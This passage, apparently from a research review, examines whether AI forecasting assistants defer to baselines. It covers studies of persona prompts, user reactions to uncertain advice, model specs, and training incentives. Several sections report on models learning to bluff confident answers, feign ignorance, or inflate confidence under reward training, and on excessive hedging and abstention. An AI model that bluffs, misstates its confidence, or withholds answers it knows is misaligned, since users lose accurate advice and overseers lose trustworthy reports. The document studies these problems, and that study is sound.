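Okumura attributes this to the models putting helpfulness ahead of caution, perhaps because of how developers train them. But the academic version and the follow-up both mention causal relationships, and the advisory version doesn't, so the models may have just addressed the subject each prompt raised. An advisory prompt that also mentioned causes would separate the two explanations. Either way, a user who doesn't know to ask about causes won't hear about the problem.

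The percentages are also less precise than they look. Each is based on 60 answers, but these are ten repetitions of six cases on one topic, all in Japanese. A limit of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer may have cut off some long proposals before they reached their caveats. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its advisory answers without seeing the scores and agreed with 90% of the scores.

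### Accuracy and confidence

An expert role would be worth some loss of candor if it made answers more accurate, but in tests by Basil and colleagues it rarely did. They gave six models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, asking each question 25 times per prompt. On the science questions, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the role matched the subject. The only significant gain there, about 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from telling the model that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With this many comparisons, a few odd results are likely. On the other questions, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, by up to about 9 points.

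*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Roles improved scores on tasks where format and tone matter, such as writing and extracting information. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In one of their examples, a small model correctly worked out a simple dice probability, but got it wrong when told to be a math expert.

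Expert roles don't always lower accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks. For every model, expert roles left accuracy unchanged or improved it in at least 78% of the tasks. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, so some of a role's effect may come from adding any text at all.

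A model's stated confidence is more relevant to whether it admits ignorance than its accuracy is. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked three models from 2024 how many of ten science questions they would get right. The models gave higher estimates when playing experts and lower ones when playing laypeople, but their accuracy stayed about the same. If this carries over to forecasting, a model playing a currency strategist would move further from the baseline without having any more information, which would worsen its expected score.

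### Forecasts made in a role

For economic forecasts, roles seem to make little difference. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters in the roles of 2,368 economists, for 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. The model also received the bank's latest press release and current economic figures. The typical error differed by 0.01 percentage points from that of runs with no role, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.31).

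The invented economists also agreed almost completely, with a typical spread of 0.04 percentage points in their forecasts of the next year's inflation, against 0.24 among the human forecasters. They agreed partly because the researchers kept only descriptions with a neutral tone. Still, a user who asks one model for the views of several experts mostly gets the same view repeated.

Only the last six rounds came after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memory may have helped in the earlier rounds. The study also covers only central estimates. A role could leave the estimate unchanged but still make the model give too narrow a range around it, and Iadisernia and Camassa leave that question to future work.

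Other forecasting studies report different results for roles. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) reports that the type of role clearly affected labor-market forecasts. A general researcher role did better than combinations that included an economics role, possibly because the economics role made the model focus on very specific facts.

The closest test of boldness is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, using four models from 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the others changed it or added to it.

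| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | |
| Superforecaster role | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 13.7 points | 0.000 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way | 19.9 points | +0.030 |

The superforecaster role made the forecasts bolder, meaning further from 50%, but no more accurate. A bolder forecast can also be closer to the baseline. If similar events happen 5% of the time, for example, moving from 40% to 30% is a step toward that baseline. The study didn't measure distance from each question's baseline, so its results can't show whether the role moved forecasts toward the baselines or away from them.

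The Bayesian prompt, which told the models to start with a probability and update it, led to the boldest forecasts and clearly worsened accuracy. Starting from the base rate seemed to help a little, but the gain was significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. A later prompt, called "Mandatory Probability + Base Rate Fallback", had no detectable effect on accuracy.

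Permission to abstain had a much larger effect on behavior. When a prompt told the models not to forecast questions they believed they couldn't forecast, they declined about 40% of the questions. With the other prompts, about 2% of forecasts were missing. The published scores don't show whether the models declined the right questions. Checking that would require comparing the accuracy of the control forecasts on the questions they declined and the questions they answered.

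### Roles that make a model more cautious

Some roles make models less willing to answer. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually saying that it lacked the relevant expertise. An economist role made it decline physics questions that it might have answered correctly. This shows that a role can trigger an admission of ignorance that reflects the character's expertise rather than the model's ability to answer.

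Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect with a "safety monitor" role. On one test, it raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Models seem to adopt the habits that a role suggests, and for some professions these include caution.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that expert roles in general lead to more cautious language. They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers. Answers given in a role were longer and often included extra caveats. When the role was chosen to fit each question, the average score for safety rose from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 5 and expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55.

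This is limited counterevidence to the idea that expert framing always suppresses caution. The finding about caveats comes from reading examples rather than from a count. The benefits were greatest in medicine and psychology, whereas in finance the answers without a role had the highest overall score. A generic instruction such as "You are an expert economist" slightly lowered the safety score, to 4.63. More caveats also don't mean that a forecast is closer to the baseline, since an assistant can list five risks and still say the euro has a 65% chance of rising.

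### Lost ability or suppressed expression

Suppressed expression is the better explanation for the AI identity results. The same models almost always disclosed that they were AI when they were not assigned a human career, and many did so within the role once they had permission. The causal study suggests the same explanation. Its follow-up sentence contained no facts about the cases and named none of their flaws, so the models were able to find the problems themselves and had left them out.

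But a prompt can restore cautious language without restoring good judgment. In all six of Okumura's cases, the evidence was too weak to support the causal claim, so a model that doubted every such claim would have scored perfectly. The study needed some cases with strong evidence, such as a well-run randomized trial, to check whether the models would doubt those too.

When a prompt leads a model to abstain, the abstention can reflect genuine uncertainty or just compliance with the prompt. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that a system prompt describing when to say "I don't know" made models abstain more without significantly reducing how often they answered questions they should answer. But *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that merely adding an "Unknown" option made models choose it even on questions they could answer correctly.

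A model can state that it is an AI without working anything out, but to report that it has no forecasting edge, it first has to determine where it lacks one. This is feasible for broad categories such as exchange rates, where the evidence is well known, but much harder for single questions. In the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, a model's stated confidence didn't reveal where it would beat the baseline. The right prompt might get a model to state that it can't predict the euro, but probably not to pick out the few elections on which its forecast is better than the market's.

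A company could keep the role and add a rule, such as ending every forecast with the market price, but the role may make the model less likely to follow the rule. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a role, along with rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. With a role, the models' accuracy in following these rules was 17 to 30 points lower, though most of them gave answers with more expert depth. According to the abstract, roles also increased unsupported specifics, such as invented references, but the measured changes were small and went in both directions. Any rule about baselines therefore needs testing with the role the company will use.

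### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether an expert role makes a model less willing to defer to a baseline. To test this, researchers would give the same model the same questions and information under a neutral prompt, under an expert role, and under that role with explicit permission to say it has no edge. They would record the model's independent forecast, then show it the baseline and measure how much weight its final answer gives to its own forecast. They should also record the range around the forecast and whether the model says it is deferring. The same design could test other cues, such as a professional-looking panel of market data.

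Researchers can do much of this without waiting for outcomes, because they can measure how far an answer is from the baseline as soon as the model gives it. Suppose a model with no role puts the chance of a move in its favored direction at 52% on three-month currency questions, and the strategist role raises this to 60%. If both directions are in fact equally likely, the expected penalty rises from 0.0004 to 0.01. Researchers would need about 400 independent questions to confirm from outcomes alone that the 60% forecasts are worse than 50%, but they could detect the shift itself much sooner.

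The test also needs questions on which the model can beat the baseline, such as whether it will rain tomorrow when the model can look up a forecast. Otherwise a prompt that makes the model always give the baseline would appear to work perfectly, even though it would also make the model replace a good forecast with the seasonal average.

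## User studies of advisors that admit they have no edge

An assistant can correctly give the baseline and still fail its user, who may dislike the answer, ignore it or use it badly. These are separate problems, since a user can like an answer without acting on it, or act on it and end up worse off. The experiments with human advisors mostly cover whether people like the advice and follow it, and less often whether they decide well.

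### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

Earlier research suggested that people prefer confident advisors to uncertain ones, but it didn't separate how confident the advisor seemed from how certain the advice was. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separates the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. In nine of the studies they then rated the advice, and in the other two they chose between two advisors.

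Participants judged advisors who were "not sure" less favorably than confident ones, as in the earlier research. However, they rated advice that gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or that called one event "more likely" than another, at least as highly as certain advice, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the work, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. When they had to choose an advisor, most leaned towards one who included the uncertainty. But they disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably".

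People may therefore react differently to "There's a 50% chance that the euro will rise" and "I'm not sure whether the euro will rise", although the two sentences give nearly the same information about the euro. The second sentence is about the advisor, so a listener could conclude that a better advisor would know. That conclusion is mostly wrong for a three-month exchange rate forecast.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people follow uncertain advice. Participants could use the advisor's forecast or their own. Some saw the advisor's forecast with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

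This is encouraging for an assistant that gives a baseline with its spread, but an interval could also make a bad forecast more persuasive. Suppose the euro costs 1.10 dollars and an assistant that expects a rise gives an 80% range of 1.12 to 1.16 for three months from now. If the rate follows a random walk with a three-month standard deviation of 4%, it will end up in that range only about 24% of the time. The user can't see this from one answer, so the assistant has to base the range on how much the rate usually moves, not on how confident it is in its view.

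### When advisors compete for buyers

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) is less encouraging. In its experiments, advisors trying to sell their advice were overconfident, and this helped them sell it. They were overconfident even when the researchers paired each one with a customer, but competition with other sellers made them more overconfident.

*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press account of Moore's work reposted by the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, describes a weight-guessing game in which buyers could see each adviser's confidence, but not the estimate, before paying. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or reject a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong,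 but confidence had a stronger effect on their choices.

These buyers seem to contradict the participants who didn't mind a range or a probability. One likely reason is that the buyers had to choose before they saw the advice, so stated confidence was one of their few clues to its quality. It was a reasonable clue at first, because people who know more can usually be more precise. Participants who see the advice can judge it directly. Neither set of experiments seems to have varied whether people saw the advice before choosing, so this explanation is a guess.

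People choosing which assistant to pay for are more like the buyers in the weight game than people who already have an assistant's answer about the euro in front of them. If one assistant says "about even" and another says "up", the second may well seem better informed. Experience corrects this impression slowly, because an assistant that picks directions at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting its first three calls right. Developers can also pass this preference for confidence on to a model when they train it on human ratings.

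### A cheerful advisor and a careful one

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) measured what people thought of an AI advisor and how well they made decisions afterwards. They got valid data from 60 of the 64 people they recruited at a university. Every advisor ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

Each participant played an invented investor, for example one who wants steady dividends from established companies. The advisor asked about the investor's preferences, then discussed four shares in separate conversations. The participant then ranked the shares. The researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and a financial expert's, which reflected how well each share suited the investor. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

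In one half of the study, participants tried two advisors and rated both on a seven-point scale. The prompt made one advisor extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other conscientious but also neurotic and less agreeable.

| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | none reported |
| "I am willing to use this advisor" | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
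| Content to rely on the advisor (emotional trust) | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.60 |
| Advisor knows the stock well | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.54 |
| Overall satisfaction | 5.58 | 5.27 | 0.18 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people trusted the extroverted advisor more although its advice was worse, but the evidence for both claims is weaker than this suggests. Across all participants, only willingness to use the advisor differed significantly. Emotional trust differed significantly (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034) only among people whose preferences both advisors had mostly understood, and the averages imply that this group had just 17 people. The researchers tested seven questions in each of two groups. If those 14 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low more than a third of the time.

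When people rank four shares at random, their correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.58. With around 30 people per advisor, a gap of 0.14 between the two averages is about what chance would produce.

The other half of the study gives better evidence that people can't judge the advice. In it, 29 people compared an advisor that had received their preferences with one that hadn't. Their rankings of the shares correlated better with the expert's when they used the first advisor (0.31 against 0.11), and the correlation was 0.48 when that advisor had their preferences right. When it had them wrong, the correlation was −0.23, so people leaned towards the wrong shares, though that figure comes from only about seven people. Yet participants gave both advisors the same average score, 5.69, for knowing the stock. The only rating that differed significantly was for how much financial knowledge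 they felt the advisor provided. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a user decided well.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of stated uncertainty. The conscientious advisor used more uncertain words than the extroverted one, and some participants found it less confident. But it also used more negative words and fewer positive ones, so people may have disliked its negative tone rather than its uncertainty. Neither advisor was built to admit that it had no edge. A cleaner experiment would change only the statement of uncertainty and record the user's rating, choice and result. Until then, it seems sensible to write answers that defer to the baseline in a friendly tone, since a cheerful assistant can still put the chance of a rise at 50%.

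### A deferring answer about the euro

Suppose someone will receive 10,000 euros in three months and has to use them to pay a bill of 10,500 dollars. A euro now costs 1.10 dollars, and the exchange rate has a yearly volatility (standard deviation) of 8%, which for a random walk means 4% over three months. On a bell curve, 80% of outcomes are within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, so the 80% range is about 5% in either direction, or 1.04 to 1.16 dollars.

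A good deferring answer might read:

> The euro is about as likely to rise as to fall. My forecast for three months from now is today's rate, $1.10, with an 80% chance that it will be between $1.04 and $1.16. Your €10,000 would then bring in $10,400 to $11,600. I'm using today's rate because I have no record of predicting the euro better than that. Unexpected news from either central bank would change the forecast, but I can't predict the direction. There's about a one-in-eight chance that you won't have enough for the $10,500 bill. If that would be a serious problem, you could ask your bank what it would charge to fix the rate now for at least half of the money. Could you cover a shortfall from savings?

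The answer starts with the forecast and its range, which express kinds of uncertainty that participants in the 2018 studies didn't penalize. The admission that the assistant has no edge comes later because it most resembles "I'm not sure", and it refers to a track record so that it doesn't sound like a lack of effort. Whether this order helps is untested. A user who trusts the assistant less on the direction of the euro because of the admission is reacting correctly.

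The range assumes 8% volatility, so the assistant should look up a recent figure. If the true volatility is 12%, the correct 80% range is about 1.02 to 1.18, and the range based on 8% will contain the outcome only about 61% of the time. Since people seem to follow forecasts more readily when they include ranges, an assistant that gives too narrow a range could do real harm.

The last part of the answer is the most useful. If the person fixes the rate for half of the money at about 1.10, they are sure of 5,500 dollars and will fall short only if the euro drops below 1.00. Before fees, this cuts the risk of falling short from one in eight to about one in a hundred, and nobody has to predict the euro's direction.

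A confident directional call might be "The euro should climb to 1.15, because the Federal Reserve is likely to cut rates." A person who believes this will expect 11,500 dollars and see no reason to fix the rate. Under the baseline forecast, the chance that the euro reaches 1.15 is about one in eight, the same as the chance that the money won't cover the bill. If the euro rises, which happens about half the time, the person may trust the next call more.

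A bare refusal such as "Exchange rates are unpredictable, so please consult a financial professional" is true, and a bank could help. But the person doesn't learn how large the risk is or that a simple step nearly removes it, so they can't judge whether calling the bank is worthwhile.

The assistant also has to find out what the person needs. In the lab study, the AI advisors identified 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the investor who liked risk, they identified only 53%, and guessing would have given 50%. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the model sometimes invented preferences. A question like "How much do you need, and by when?" is harder to misunderstand than one about risk tolerance.

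### What OpenAI asks of its models

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. It lists predictions about the future as one source of uncertainty. By this standard, the euro answer should include its range, because the range affects whether the person should fix the rate.

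The same version ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. When to guess also depends on how many points each outcome is worth. Suppose the scores fall one point at a time, from 2 for a confident right answer to −2 for a confident wrong one. An assistant with a 51.5% chance of getting the euro's direction right would average 0.06 points for a confident call, 0.03 for a hedged one and 0 for no answer, so the confident call would score best with almost no evidence behind it. For confidence to beat hedging only when the chance of being right is above 90%, a confident mistake would have to lose 10 points instead of 2.

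OpenAI adds that the ranking isn't a reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. A deferring answer also avoids the problem, because it doesn't pick a direction. For example, the assistant can confidently answer, "About even, and probably between 1.04 and 1.16."

The 2025 version has another default that is harder to defend for forecasts: OpenAI tells the model to express uncertainty in conversational language, with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I think", and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly requests them. If the findings about human advisors carry over to AI, this is close to the opposite of what users prefer, since people disliked advisors who were "not sure" but accepted numerical probabilities. The default does allow ranges for uncertain quantities, so an assistant could give 1.04 to 1.16, but it would have to leave out the 80% and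 the one-in-eight chance. "You might not have enough" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, which call for different decisions. A company that deploys an assistant for financial questions should therefore ask for probabilities in its instructions.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The model also shouldn't adopt a perspective just because it thinks the user wants to hear it, so it shouldn't predict a rise just because the user is obviously hoping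 for one. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, so these standards aren't evidence of how an assistant will answer.

Another of the five values is human agency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead point out relevant information and overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to the user. On the euro, it should explain what fixing the rate would do without pressing the user to do it.

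Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a user who asks "Just tell me, up or down?", because a one-word answer would hide the uncertainty. The 2025 version has an example that could help, in which a user insists that the model take a side in a debate and the model openly flips an imaginary coin. An advisor could similarly answer "Up, but that's a coin flip", which gives the user what they asked for without pretending to know.

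Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he describes as emphasizing character and virtue. A rule can specify the baseline a model should give for exchange rates, while a model that relies on character has to work out for itself that honesty requires deferring to that baseline. This may be harder on familiar questions but more useful on questions that no rule covers.

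Developers also try to reduce needless hedging. OpenAI's release notes describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) still objects that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats when a plain yes or no would be correct. This is one user's impression, but the problem is real, because readers who see a caveat on every answer will probably stop reading the caveats.

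One way to tell whether a statement of uncertainty is useful is to ask whether removing it could change what the user does. The person with the bill might not call the bank if the advisor left out the one-in-eight chance, but they would do the same thing with or without being told that "currency markets can be volatile".

### Is deferring a way to avoid the question?

When an assistant gives today's exchange rate as its forecast, with an 80% range around it, users can check the answer in a way they can't check a refusal. If the assistant gives 100 such answers on separate occasions, about 20 of the outcomes should fall outside the range. If 40 do, the assistant's ranges are too narrow, and anyone who kept the answers can show it. A user might still reasonably complain that they asked for a judgment and got today's rate back, but the answer isn't evasive, because it commits to a range.

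The complaint is stronger when the user already knows the baseline. A company treasurer who watches the exchange rate all day gains nothing from hearing that it is 1.10 and may move by 4%. If the treasurer asks what the assistant thinks, the assistant should give its independent forecast, say that it has no record of beating the market, and explain which facts the forecast is based on. The treasurer can then check whether any of those facts are new.

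An assistant should abstain when there is no useful baseline to defer to. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a word's MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a computer calculates from the text. A model that hasn't memorized the hash has practically no chance of guessing it, and an average of other hashes would be meaningless. OpenAI recommends that the model say it isn't sure and name a tool that can calculate the hash.

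## Training studies on whether guessing is rewarded over deferring

An assistant that predicts a rise in the euro without good evidence may have learned to do so in training. Developers reward a model's answers in two main ways. In preference training, judges pick the better forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In training on checkable answers, a program compares each answer with a known solution, such as the result of a math problem. Both can teach a model to guess, because judges may prefer confident answers and the program may score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

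### How a small preference grows in training

Suppose judges compare two answers about the euro. One predicts a rise and explains why, while the other says a rise and a fall are about equally likely. If the judges prefer the first answer 60% of the time, it earns more reward, even if such predictions are right only half the time.

Reward models usually rely on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which links the chance that judges prefer answer A to answer B to the difference between the two rewards:

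$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The developers then train the assistant to earn higher rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

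With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. An assistant that used to give the two answers equally often would now predict a rise about 58 times for each time it says "about even".

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the odds would be only 2.25 to 1. If the judges' preference were 52% instead of 60%, the odds would be about 2.2 to 1 even at a strength of 0.1. Real training often stops well before the optimum, and judges also care about things other than confidence. The formula would equally amplify a preference for deferring, so the direction of the effect depends on which answers judges and reward models favor.

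### Measured bias against hedging

In an early test, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that an open reward model penalized hedges but didn't favor emphatic claims. The model scored openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human choices that such models learn from. Across four public datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones.

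Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached a high or low confidence score to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence version, even when the answer was poor. The researchers also compared four small open models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the trained versions gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions used more of the scale.

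Newer reward models also penalize hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. The tests compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." When X was wrong, all five models significantly favored the direct version. When X was right, hedging it made the models an average of 22.6% less accurate at choosing it over a wrong answer.

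Developers can reduce this bias. Fein and colleagues found and removed a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers. The models then favored direct answers on questions where they could already pick out the right answer, and hedged answers where they couldn't. Leng and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on answers judges had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. For one model, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on school math by 6.44 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

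The retraining method would be less useful for forecasts because it treats the judges' choice as a sign that the answer is good. If judges prefer the euro prediction for its detailed explanation, the method would teach the reward model to favor even more confidence in that prediction.

These tests also used hedges that mention the advisor's own doubts, the kind people disliked in the user studies. None compared a directional forecast with an answer like "about even, and probably between 1.04 and 1.16", which states the uncertainty without sounding unsure. A reward model might penalize that answer much less than a remark about doubts.

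Some papers argue that preference training rewards confidence but don't test the claim. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) claims that human raters penalize admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound knowledgeable. One example is a model that states the current time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then backs down when challenged. This explanation is plausible, but the model could also make up a time because it learned from text in which people usually answer such questions. DeVilling usefully distinguishes a model's internal probabilities from its wording. A model can assign an answer a 60% probability of being right and still state it as fact.

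### Why guessing pays on a quiz

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that some false answers originate in pretraining, before any judge scores the model's answers. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns, so it must have learned the date from its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

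Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting the model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing.

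Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ and an abstention earns 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - c(1-p)$. Answering is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
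| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

(Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

This argument shows which behavior earns the highest score on a test. The scoring affects how an assistant behaves only to the extent that developers train for such scores or use the same grading in training, as many do for math and code.

### Stating the penalty and training with it

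Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether stating the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to make models abstain. They gave eleven frontier models math, medical and science questions, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their score. The stated penalty ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and a higher penalty hardly changed this. A model that gets 10% of answers wrong with a penalty of 100 averages about −9 points per question, while always abstaining would score zero.

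The researchers conclude that prompts can't override what training has taught, but other evidence is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that raising the stated threshold barely changed how often open models abstained. It also cites work in which frontier models did abstain more as the penalty grew, though they still didn't maximize their score. They chose better when researchers separated the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another study the paper cites, GPT-4o abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions although it only needed to be 10% confident to answer.

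Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, which they call Reinforced Hesitation. On hard math problems, a penalty of 1 reduced a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, only 2.75% of its answers were wrong, but it abstained on 34% of the problems and got about 63% right. If each mistake loses 10 points, this more cautious model averages 0.35 points per problem, against −0.25 for the model trained with no penalty. If mistakes lose no points, it averages about 0.63 against 0.89.

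Developers can also vary the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of $a$ for "I don't know", answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above $(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer above | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
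|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of questions right and 32.5% wrong. After training with the highest reward for abstaining, it therefore gave up nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. That can still be sensible if an answer is worth giving only when it has at least a 65% chance of being right. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

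On open-ended math problems, Granite almost never output "I don't know" before this training, so the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The researchers first had to show it examples of abstaining. Training an assistant to defer could have the same problem if the assistant never gives the baseline.

### When training teaches bluffing or false ignorance

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training on checkable answers makes a model bluff. In one of their tasks, the model says whether a short computer program works. If it answers "buggy", it has to give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. The checker can't confirm "correct", so that answer always earns a reward of $b$, even when the program is buggy. An honest attempt to find a bug earns $r$ if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$. Attempting is the better choice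 on a buggy program when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The researchers trained small models with this ratio on both sides of 1. No run above 1 ended in widespread bluffing. Runs well below 1 usually did, but some runs just below 1 recovered because the model improved at the task before it stopped trying. Rewarding honest attempts too much caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

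On a related logic task, the researchers could still tell true cases from false ones from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff. Training had changed these models' answers much more than their ability to work out the correct ones. A confident forecast in preference training resembles the unchecked answer "correct" because it can earn a reward even if it turns out to be wrong.

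When abstaining earns a guaranteed reward, a model may claim not to know things it does know. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the formula predicts that it will stop answering once the penalty $c$ for a wrong answer exceeds $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3 for a model that gets 70% of its answers right. In the researchers' runs on school math, such a model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but nearly stopped at about 9.

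This also fits the results for Granite and Qwen. With the option to abstain but no further training, Granite got about 48% of its answers right and Qwen about 71%. Granite mostly stopped answering once the required confidence reached 50%. Qwen's success rate was above every threshold in the table, and it kept answering most questions. Rewarding an advisor too much for deferring could similarly teach it to withhold good forecasts.

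### A separate program that decides when to answer

Developers can also leave the assistant unchanged and train a separate program to decide whether to show its answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches using Qwen3-14B and trivia questions. The simplest filter asked the original model whether its answer was true, adjusted the probability it gave using past results, and showed the answer if the adjusted probability exceeded a threshold. A learned selector also decided which answers to show, after training on 8,000 earlier answers marked right or wrong.

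The filter showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Per 100 questions, the selector showed about 11 more right answers than the filter and roughly the same number of wrong ones. Changes to the model's own training brought no consistent gain, but those experiments used only 504 questions and little compute.

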